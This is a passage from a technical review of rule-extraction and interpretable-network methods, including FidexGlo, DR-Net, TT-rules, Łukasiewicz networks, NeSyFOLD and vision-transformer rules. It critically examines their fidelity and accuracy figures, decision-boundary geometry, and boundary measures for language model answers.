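The original extraction takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of features, which makes it impractical for large images. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a faster method. Fidex builds a rule around one input by repeatedly adding the threshold that raises fidelity the most. This resembles Lam and colleagues' greedy algorithm, but Fidex calculates the candidate boundaries from the weights instead of searching for them. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training input, sorts the rules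 by coverage and selects them in that order until they cover all the training data.

The method also works on random forests and similar groups of decision trees, since these already consist of thresholds. For support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with selected training examples, Bologna and colleagues add a fixed first layer that applies a staircase function to each feature, rounding it to one of a set of levels. They do the same for convolutional networks. A 64 by 64 pixel image with 255 steps per pixel has 1,044,480 possible boundaries, so Fidex searches only a random selection of them at each iteration.

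| Task and model | Model accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, DIMLP group | 97.0 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Radar signals, random forest | 93.4 | 94.3 | 98.5 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Radar signals, support vector machine | 94.2 | 93.4 | 97.3 | 25.1 | 2.5 |
| Handwritten digits, small image network | 99.4 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 6,082 | 5.5 |
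| Happy or unhappy faces, VGG | 90.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Cracks in buildings, VGG | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 1,104 | 14.2 |

The results are very good on tabular data. On faces, the rules lost 4.6 points of accuracy, and always answering "unhappy" would be right 75.3 percent of the time. When rules for different classes cover the same input, FidexGlo discards those that don't match the model's prediction, which probably inflates the fidelity scores.

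Each condition in an image rule compares the brightness of one pixel with a threshold. Bologna and colleagues show the conditions as coloured dots on the average of the images that the rule covers. For cracks, the dots mark a dark spot near the middle and bright areas elsewhere, which is easy to understand. But some of the face rules cover only about 30 training images each, and 6,765 rules are too many for a person to read. In later work, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues combine pixel values with probabilities for whole patches of the image.

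Neither DIMLP study trained the same networks without the staircase, so we don't know how much the restriction reduces accuracy. On handwritten digits, the reduction can't be more than 0.6 percentage points, because the restricted network is already 99.4 percent accurate.

### A network that is a set of rules

Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, avoid the extraction step with a network called DR-Net, which has only two layers. Its inputs are yes-or-no conditions such as "age ≤ 50", coded as 1 or 0. Each unit in the first layer computes

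y = Σ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

and outputs 1 only if y is exactly 1. That happens when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.7 for "age ≤ 50", −0.4 for "smoker" and 0 for everything else. For a non-smoker aged 40, y is 0.7 − 0.7 + 1 = 1. For a smoker of the same age it is 0.6, and for a non-smoker aged 60 it is 0.3. The unit therefore represents the rule "if age ≤ 50 and not a smoker", which depends only on the signs of the weights. The second layer selects some of these rules and gives a positive answer if at least one of them applies.

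Like NeuralLog's units, these jump from 0 to 1, which would stop ordinary training. Qiao and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the jump when computing the output but treats it as a slope when adjusting the weights. They also penalise the number of rules and conditions. The unrestricted network in their comparison has six layers with 50 units in each hidden layer:

| Dataset | DR-Net accuracy | Unrestricted network | Approximate rules | Conditions per rule |
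|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 84.4% | 87.1% | 18 | 5.2 |
| Income above $50,000 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 6 | 13.5 |
| Home equity credit | 69.7% | 70.6% | 2 | 6.3 |

The rule counts are estimates from the published totals of rules and conditions. DR-Net needed about 12 rules on a fourth dataset, of house prices.

The rules read from DR-Net match the network exactly, because each unit computes the same output as its rule for every possible input. The approximation happens before training, when a program divides numeric features such as age or income at fixed thresholds. DR-Net can't learn a boundary that falls between two of these thresholds.

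### TT-rules: listing every case

DR-Net's units can only compute an "and". *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) uses more complicated units, which stay readable because each takes at most nine yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no output. A unit can contain several layers with ordinary weights, but nine inputs have only 512 combinations, so a program can run the unit on all of them and write down its complete truth table. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest formula for the table.

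In their example, a block with 20 weights and four inputs outputs 1 for only one of the 16 combinations, 0001. Its formula is "not x₀ and not x₁ and not x₂ and x₃". The block slides along the list of features, as a convolution slides across an image, and each position gives a rule:

- not male, not a university graduate, not married, and born in the US;
- not a university graduate, not married, not born in the US, and born in the UK.

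Nobody is born in both countries, so the second rule doesn't need "not born in the US". The program removes it by marking impossible combinations in the truth table as "don't care". A final layer adds up the weights of the rules that apply, and the sign of the total determines the class.

Up to this point, the rules and the network give identical answers. Benamira and colleagues then merge blocks whose truth tables agree on at least 90 percent of their entries, which makes the rules approximate. Merging reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on the income data and 0.9 on the diabetes data, so the rules must disagree with the original network on at least that share of inputs. Benamira and colleagues don't report the fidelity.

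Before merging, the large version cost almost nothing in performance. Its AUC was 0.906 for income, compared with 0.902 for an unrestricted network. The two tied at 0.800 for home equity credit, and TT-rules was ahead by 0.742 to 0.732 on the COMPAS data. It was less accurate only on diabetes, with 58.4 percent against 60.3. The large version is hardly readable, though. The next table gives accuracy, number of rules and total size of the formulas after merging. The last column is for a rule-based linear model learned directly from the data:

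| Dataset | Large TT-rules | Small TT-rules | Rule-based linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.7%; 42; 4,893 | 66.4%; 13; 155 | 68.5%; 16; 20 |
| Income | 85.1%; 288; 22,896 | 84.2%; 130; 673 | 85.2%; 16; 23 |
| Home equity credit | 73.3%; 807; 103,763 | 72.7%; 82; 574 | 73.2%; 104; 104 |

Each "rule" in the large version has a size of about 80 to 130, so counting rules makes the model look much simpler than it is. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model matched its accuracy at a tiny fraction of the size. They add that the linear model can't handle more than two classes and failed on genetic data with over 20,000 features. On that data, TT-rules produced 1,064 rules in one case and 9,472 in another.

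Readable rules can still expose problems that testing would miss. In a very small model that predicts income, one rule depends on whether someone was born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua. Benamira and colleagues note that this model would probably do badly in South America.

*TT-Sparse* (2026) extends the idea by learning which inputs each truth table uses. Each table can represent only functions that a single hyperplane could compute, so no single table can represent XOR.

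### Łukasiewicz networks: units as logical connectives

The designs so far turn features into yes-or-no conditions. Łukasiewicz logic instead allows any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

The units in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) add a constant b to a weighted sum of their inputs, then set totals below 0 to 0 and totals above 1 to 1. If p of the weights are 1, n are −1 and the rest are 0, the unit is exactly an "and" when b = 1 − p and exactly an "or" when b = n. A negative weight negates its input, so x − y with b = 0 is "x and not y".

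Other constants cause trouble. The unit x + y + z − 1 has whole-number weights, but it is neither an "and" nor an "or". With inputs of 0 and 1, it is the M-of-N condition "2 of {x, y, z}". Leandro's procedure splits such a unit into two-input units and keeps the most similar result, measured by

λ = exp(−average error)

One candidate is "(x or y) and z", which is wrong for one of the eight combinations, x = y = 1 and z = 0. Its λ is exp(−1/8), or about 0.88. Because λ is an average for one unit, it does not limit how wrong the whole formula can be on a particular input, although Leandro describes the approximation as bounded.

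Ordinary training produces fractional weights, so Leandro tested three ways of pushing them towards whole numbers: a Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm with shortcuts between layers, a straight-through estimator, and a penalty on fractional weights. These are average accuracies over ten runs, in percent:

| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
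| Heart disease | 57.0 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| MONK-1 | 56.5 | 60.0 | 55.8 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Breast cancer | weights never settled | 57.2 | 63.2 |

On every dataset except MONK-1, the networks trained with the penalty gave the same answer for every input. The best average accuracy on heart disease was only 0.7 points higher than always giving the same answer would achieve. Leandro trained no unrestricted networks for comparison, but Craven and Shavlik's network for heart disease was 84.5 percent accurate, so the restriction appears to reduce accuracy substantially.

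The best single result is on MONK-3, a puzzle about robots. One run produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular shape or colour. The formula describes the network exactly and is 97.2 percent accurate on the puzzle, with 12 errors in 432 test cases. Leandro attributes these errors to noise in the data, but they match an exception in the puzzle's definition for robots with a green jacket and a sword.

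Leandro also presents a five-feature formula for heart disease that is 85.0 percent accurate. It supposedly comes from a run with the penalty, but it can't, because all ten of those runs scored 60.0 percent.

### A fidelity gap or an accuracy gap

Leandro writes that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap" that networks of this kind avoid. DR-Net avoids it, and so does TT-rules before merging. The restricted network still differs in accuracy from an unrestricted one, but this difference is easier to accept because anyone can measure it before choosing a model. A fidelity gap affects individual explanations, and a reader usually can't tell whether a given explanation is wrong.

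The two approaches can be roughly compared on the MAGIC data. ECLAIRE extracted 396 rules from an ordinary network, with 84.6 percent accuracy. DR-Net reached 84.4 percent with about 18 rules. The experiments split the data differently, but such a large difference in the number of rules supports Rudin's advice for tabular data with meaningful features.

The remaining loss in accuracy may also shrink. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) reports that random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published rule-learning network it tested. Its own method, FLARE, learns both the rules and their weights, and ranked level with random forests on 38 tasks. However, weighted rules are harder to follow than DR-Net's because a reader has to add up the weights of all the rules that apply instead of finding one rule that does.

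These methods don't help the inspector with a network that is already in use. Training DR-Net on the same patients' data would give a readable model, but its rules would describe DR-Net, not the hospital's network. The inspector could instead train DR-Net on the hospital network's outputs, but that is pedagogical rule extraction, which again leaves a fidelity gap between the rules and the network.

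## Rules for large image and language models

An inspector can't choose the size of the network, and many language models have billions of weights. VGG image classifiers, with about 140 million, appear to be the largest networks for which researchers have published rules with measured fidelity. Lam and colleagues' rules for VGG-19 matched the network on 97 to 99 percent of unseen images, but each condition was a weighted sum of 100,352 feature-map values. *AtomEx* measured fidelity on vision transformers, but it used scorecards instead of rules.

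### Visual patterns as conditions

Each channel of a feature map responds to some visual pattern, so a rule can use that pattern's presence as a condition. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), convolutional networks suit this approach because their individual filters tend to detect local visual concepts. ERIC (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2021) extracts such rules. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) aimed for shorter rules with *NeSyFOLD*, which can be applied to VGG-16.

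1. It runs the training images through the network and computes the norm of each channel for each image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. It gives each channel a threshold of 0.6 times its average norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the threshold is 9.5. The channel counts as on for images with a higher norm and off for the rest.
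3. It passes the table of ons and offs to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions.
4. It replaces the channel numbers in the rules with the names of objects.

FOLD-SE-M looks for conditions that cover many examples of a class and few others. If a rule still covers too many wrong examples, it swaps the right and wrong examples and learns an exception, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". One rule might be "if channel 54 is on, channel 3 is off and exception 1 does not apply, then class 2". With names in place of numbers, this becomes "if there is a bathtub and no bed, and exception 1 does not apply, then bathroom". The rules form an ordered list.

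These conditions are much easier to read than hyperplanes, but they discard a lot of information. A channel with the values (4, 0) has the same norm as one with (0, 4), so a rule can't use the position of a pattern. It also can't weigh a strong response against a weak one.

Padalkar and colleagues also tried the method on networks that they had trained further with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on only a few channels. The table gives fidelity and accuracy in percent, then the total number of conditions:

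| Task | Network accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of room | 97 | 89 / 89 / 52 | 93 / 92 / 28 | 93 / 92 / 12 |
| Three kinds of room | 94 | 82 / 81 / 118 | 85 / 84 / 49 | 87 / 86 / 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | not given / 90 / 127 | 94 / 92 / 26 | 92 / 91 / 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | not given / 75 / 176 | 83 / 79 / 60 | 82 / 78 / 23 |
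| Five kinds of room | 85 | 65 / 63 / 171 | 67 / 64 / 131 | 70 / 67 / 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 39 / 36 / 208 | 46 / 42 / 131 | 49 / 44 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 73 / 73 / 626 | 75 / 75 / 418 | 85 / 85 / 99 |

ERIC's figures come from its developers' papers, because its code is not public. Sparse training shortens the rules considerably, but the rules then describe the retrained network rather than the original. On traffic signs, the fidelity of these short rules varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

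With ten kinds of room, every rule set disagreed with the network on more than half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor features and to the loss of information in step 2, which grows with the number of classes. Poor features can't explain the result on traffic signs, where the network was 98 percent accurate but the ordinary NeSyFOLD rules matched it on only 75 percent of images. For the ten rooms, another likely cause is that the researchers built the rules from only the top-scoring tenth of the images in each class. Such images tend to be far from the decision boundary, so they contain little information about where it lies.

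Lam and colleagues' rules had a fidelity of 98.3 percent on four classes of retinal scan. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but yes-or-no conditions seem to reduce fidelity a lot. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, compromise by putting a decision tree after the convolutional layers. Each test in the tree is a hyperplane that uses only a few features, so it keeps the strength of each response but has far fewer weights to read than Lam and colleagues' hyperplanes.

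### Whether the names are right

To name a channel, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images with the highest norms from a collection in which people have labelled every pixel by object. It keeps the part of each image that the channel highlights and calculates what share of that part belongs to each object. The name includes every object whose score is within a set margin of the highest. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1". The method favours large objects, so a channel that responds to pillows could easily be named "bed".

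Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand on three of the tasks. For each test image that the rules classified correctly, they took the channels in the rule that were on and looked at the part of the image each one highlighted. They counted a name as right if at least one of its objects was visible there. Names with a wider margin passed more often, as did names from networks with sparse training. A wider margin also puts more objects in each name, which makes the test easier to pass.

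The check leaves out images that the rules got wrong, which are the ones an inspector would most want to understand. It also does not test conditions such as "no bed". That condition is accurate only if the channel is on whenever a bed is present, and testing this would require counting the photographs of beds for which the channel is off.

Another approach does without names. In *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, Bologna and Fossati (2020) first extract rules whose conditions are thresholds on filter outputs. For each of these rules, they then extract pixel-based rules that predict whether it applies. This divides a hard problem into many easier ones that computers can solve in parallel. They report high fidelity on handwritten digits and images of skin cancer. But, as in FidexGlo, they settle conflicts between rules in favour of the network's answer, which makes the rules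 look better than they are.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between all the patches in each layer. It collects the result in a list of numbers (768 in the common ViT-Base design), from which the last layer computes the logits. No part of this list has to correspond to a single visual pattern, so the list doesn't provide ready-made conditions for rules.

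Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore replace the last layer with 128 new units and retrain the network. The training loss has three parts. One rewards similar outputs for images of the same class, another pushes each output towards 0 or 1, and the last keeps most outputs near 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the units. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules were 99 percent accurate:

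- if there is a bed, then bedroom;
- else if there is no water cooler, tray, refrigerator or range, then bathroom;
- else if there is a refrigerator, then kitchen.

About 10 rules with 14 conditions classified ten kinds of room with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an ordinary ViT-Base. On traffic signs, 43 rules with 51 conditions reached 98 percent, compared with 99 percent for the ViT-Base.

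The paper gives no fidelity figures, but the accuracies imply that the rules and the ordinary transformer disagree on at least 18 percent of the images of ten rooms. The rules therefore describe that transformer poorly. The 18-point gain probably comes from the new training loss, because rules can't add information that the units lack. Giving the retrained network an ordinary last layer would show how much the rules themselves raise or lower accuracy.

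The names are also less reliable than for convolutional networks. Padalkar and Gupta found that one of the three units in the rules above consistently responded to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. They also mention VisionLogic, a 2025 system that links units to visual concepts using causal tests, which should give stronger evidence than overlap with labelled pixels.

The rules may be short mainly because the units do most of the classifying. Training encourages each unit to respond to images of one class, and the rules use about as many units as there are classes: 3 for three rooms, 12 for ten rooms and 44 for 43 signs. A unit named "bed" may actually detect bedrooms. In that case the first rule amounts to little more than "if the network detects a bedroom, then bedroom", and it does not explain why the transformer detected one.

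### How close and how curved the boundaries are

Rules of any form have to follow the network's decision boundaries. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured those boundaries directly in pixel space. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1.

For each of 100 correctly classified images, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. They did this for networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which includes images altered to mislead the network. The accuracies they report imply the following shares of images with a boundary within a given distance:

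| Distance | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A distance of 0.5 is tiny. Spread evenly over an image, it changes each colour value by less than 1 percent of its range. The search may have missed closer boundaries, so the true distances could be smaller.

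The boundary was also close in random directions between the ones the researchers had found, and the distance to it grew slowly as they added more directions. Images that mislead the network therefore fill large regions around a photograph rather than being isolated points near it.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how much the boundaries bend. Let F be the logit of the image's class minus the logit of another class, so the boundary is where F = 0. The curvature in a direction u along the boundary is

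κ(u) = −uᵀHu / |∇F|

where u has length 1, ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image, negative where it bends away and zero where it is flat. A ReLU network's boundary is flat except at its folds, so they used networks with a smooth activation function.

Every measured boundary point curved positively in some directions and negatively in others, like a saddle. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and more distant. Training made much more difference than the network's design or accuracy. Adversarial training also increased the variety of classes near an image for eight of the ten classes.

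### Splitting a network along its boundaries

Splitting a large network into a smaller network for each class can make it easier to describe. Lee and colleagues tested whether this is possible without moving the boundaries. For each class, they used training to choose about half of the units to keep, and left the weights unchanged. The training data included inputs very close to the boundary, which they found with a search like the one in the patent version of Lam and colleagues' method.

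A split passed the test if it met three conditions. Together, the parts had to agree with the original network on at least 90 percent of the inputs near the boundary, defined as the fifth of all inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest logits. Any two parts could share at most half of the units that either used, and each part had to drop at least 30 percent of the network's units.

Only one of the four combinations of network and task passed. BERT-small, a small language model, passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, and its parts disagreed with it on 5.2 percent of the inputs near the boundary. It failed when it sorted news articles into four classes, with 21.3 percent disagreement. Two image networks, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10. Methods that preserved the image networks' answers produced nearly identical parts.

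Lee and colleagues conclude that language models store information about different classes in separate places, while image networks spread it over shared features. One success and one failure are weak evidence for the claim about language models. The successful parts overlapped by at most 36 percent, which is close to the 33 percent average for two random halves of a network. The result may therefore reflect many spare units in BERT-small rather than separate units for each class.

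### What this implies for rules with a few hyperplanes

Neither study extracted rules, so the following points are inferences.

A rule on raw pixels for one of the networks with ordinary training may cover a test photograph that lies more than 0.5 away from all of the rule's hyperplanes. The rule then also covers a slightly altered copy that the network puts in another class, so it is false in Wurm's strict sense, even if it is right about every real photograph. To avoid this, the rule's hyperplanes would have to pass very close to every image it covers, which is hardly possible with a few hyperplanes and thousands of images.

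Curvature is a further problem because a hyperplane that touches the boundary at one point is about κd²/2 away from it at a distance d along the boundary, where κ is the curvature. Two images that differ by 0.2 in every colour value are about 11 apart. Over that distance, a curvature of 0.01 produces an error of 0.6, more than the distance from any of the test images to the boundary. Errors from positive and negative curvature may partly cancel out.

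The saddle shape also matters because a convex polytope can't curve inward. A hyperplane that touches the boundary where it bends away from the image excludes inputs of the image's own class, which reduces coverage, while one that touches it where it bends around the image includes inputs of another class, which reduces fidelity. A single convex polytope can't match a smooth boundary with both kinds of curvature, however many hyperplanes it uses.

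Lam and colleagues' rules avoid some of these problems because they apply to feature maps. A small change in pixels can change a feature map enough to move the image out of the polytope. The boundaries may also be flatter in feature space, since only the network's later layers remain. The rules' high fidelity shows that a few hyperplanes can separate real photographs in that space, but not that the polytopes have the same shape as the network's regions.

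Adversarial training might make rules more accurate, because a hyperplane should stay close to a flatter boundary over a longer distance. But with more classes near each image, a rule may need more hyperplanes. Someone could test this by extracting rules from the same network trained with and without adversarial training.

### Boundaries between a language model's answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the whole answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", each token is a class and the usual definition of a boundary applies. The model computes all the logits in one run, so finding the two highest is easy.

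Longer answers are harder because every possible sequence of tokens is a separate class. A model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens has about 10^170,000 of them. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, measure how close a prompt x is to a boundary without listing them all. Their measure is

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))²

where y₁ and y₂ are the two most likely answers and P is the probability that the model gives them. Φ is zero exactly on a boundary, where the two are equally likely.

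To estimate Φ, they sample K answers and use the two most likely ones in the sample. Suppose a model's possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The true value of Φ is (log 1.25)² = 0.05. If the sample misses the second answer but contains the third, the estimate is (log 5)² = 2.59, which makes the prompt look much further from the boundary than it is. With K = 10, the chance of missing the second answer is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent.

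Liang and colleagues give several limits on the error. The main one states that, with a probability of nearly 1 − δ when the top answer is common, the error is at most

2R²·√(log(4/δ) / (2K))

where R is the difference in log-probability between the most and least likely answers in the sample. This can't be right in general. Suppose one answer has a probability of 50 percent, another has 0.01 percent, and about 500,000 others have 0.0001 percent each. A sample of 1,000 misses the second answer about 90 percent of the time. The estimate is then about 172 when the true value is 73, an error of 100, but with δ = 0.05 the formula allows only 16.

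Another of their results avoids this problem by accounting for the chance of missing the second answer. If that answer has probability p, log(2/δ)/p samples are enough to get the exact value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, that is about 3,700 samples when p is 0.001 and 3.7 billion when p is one in a billion, as it can easily be for long answers.

In tests with a language model of 1 billion weights, Liang and colleagues compared smaller samples of answers with a sample of 20,000. With 10,000 answers, the error in Φ was below 64 about 90 percent of the time. They consider errors of this size acceptable because Φ is a square. But an error of 64 can make an exact tie look as if one answer is about 3,000 (e⁸) times as likely as the other, so the method may fail to recognise a boundary.

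They also used the method to compare models with 7 to 8 billion weights before and after safety training. On harmful requests, Φ was lower and varied less after training, which they interpreted as a strong preference for refusing. A low Φ shows only that the two most likely answers are close to a tie. Those answers could be two wordings of the same refusal, or a refusal and a harmful answer, so someone has to read them.

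Φ also doesn't identify which words in a prompt put it on one side of a boundary, which a rule would have to do. Hyperplanes don't apply to prompts directly because there is no halfway point between two words. They could apply to the numbers inside the model, but a person would then need to know what those numbers represent.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes only individual features in a transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens. A rule might be "if the name of a French city appears earlier in the text, this feature is on". This describes one step inside the model, not its answer. Explaining an answer would require linking the rules for many features across many layers, which produces either a long chain of rules, as in xDNN(ASP), or many more rules, as in DeepRED.
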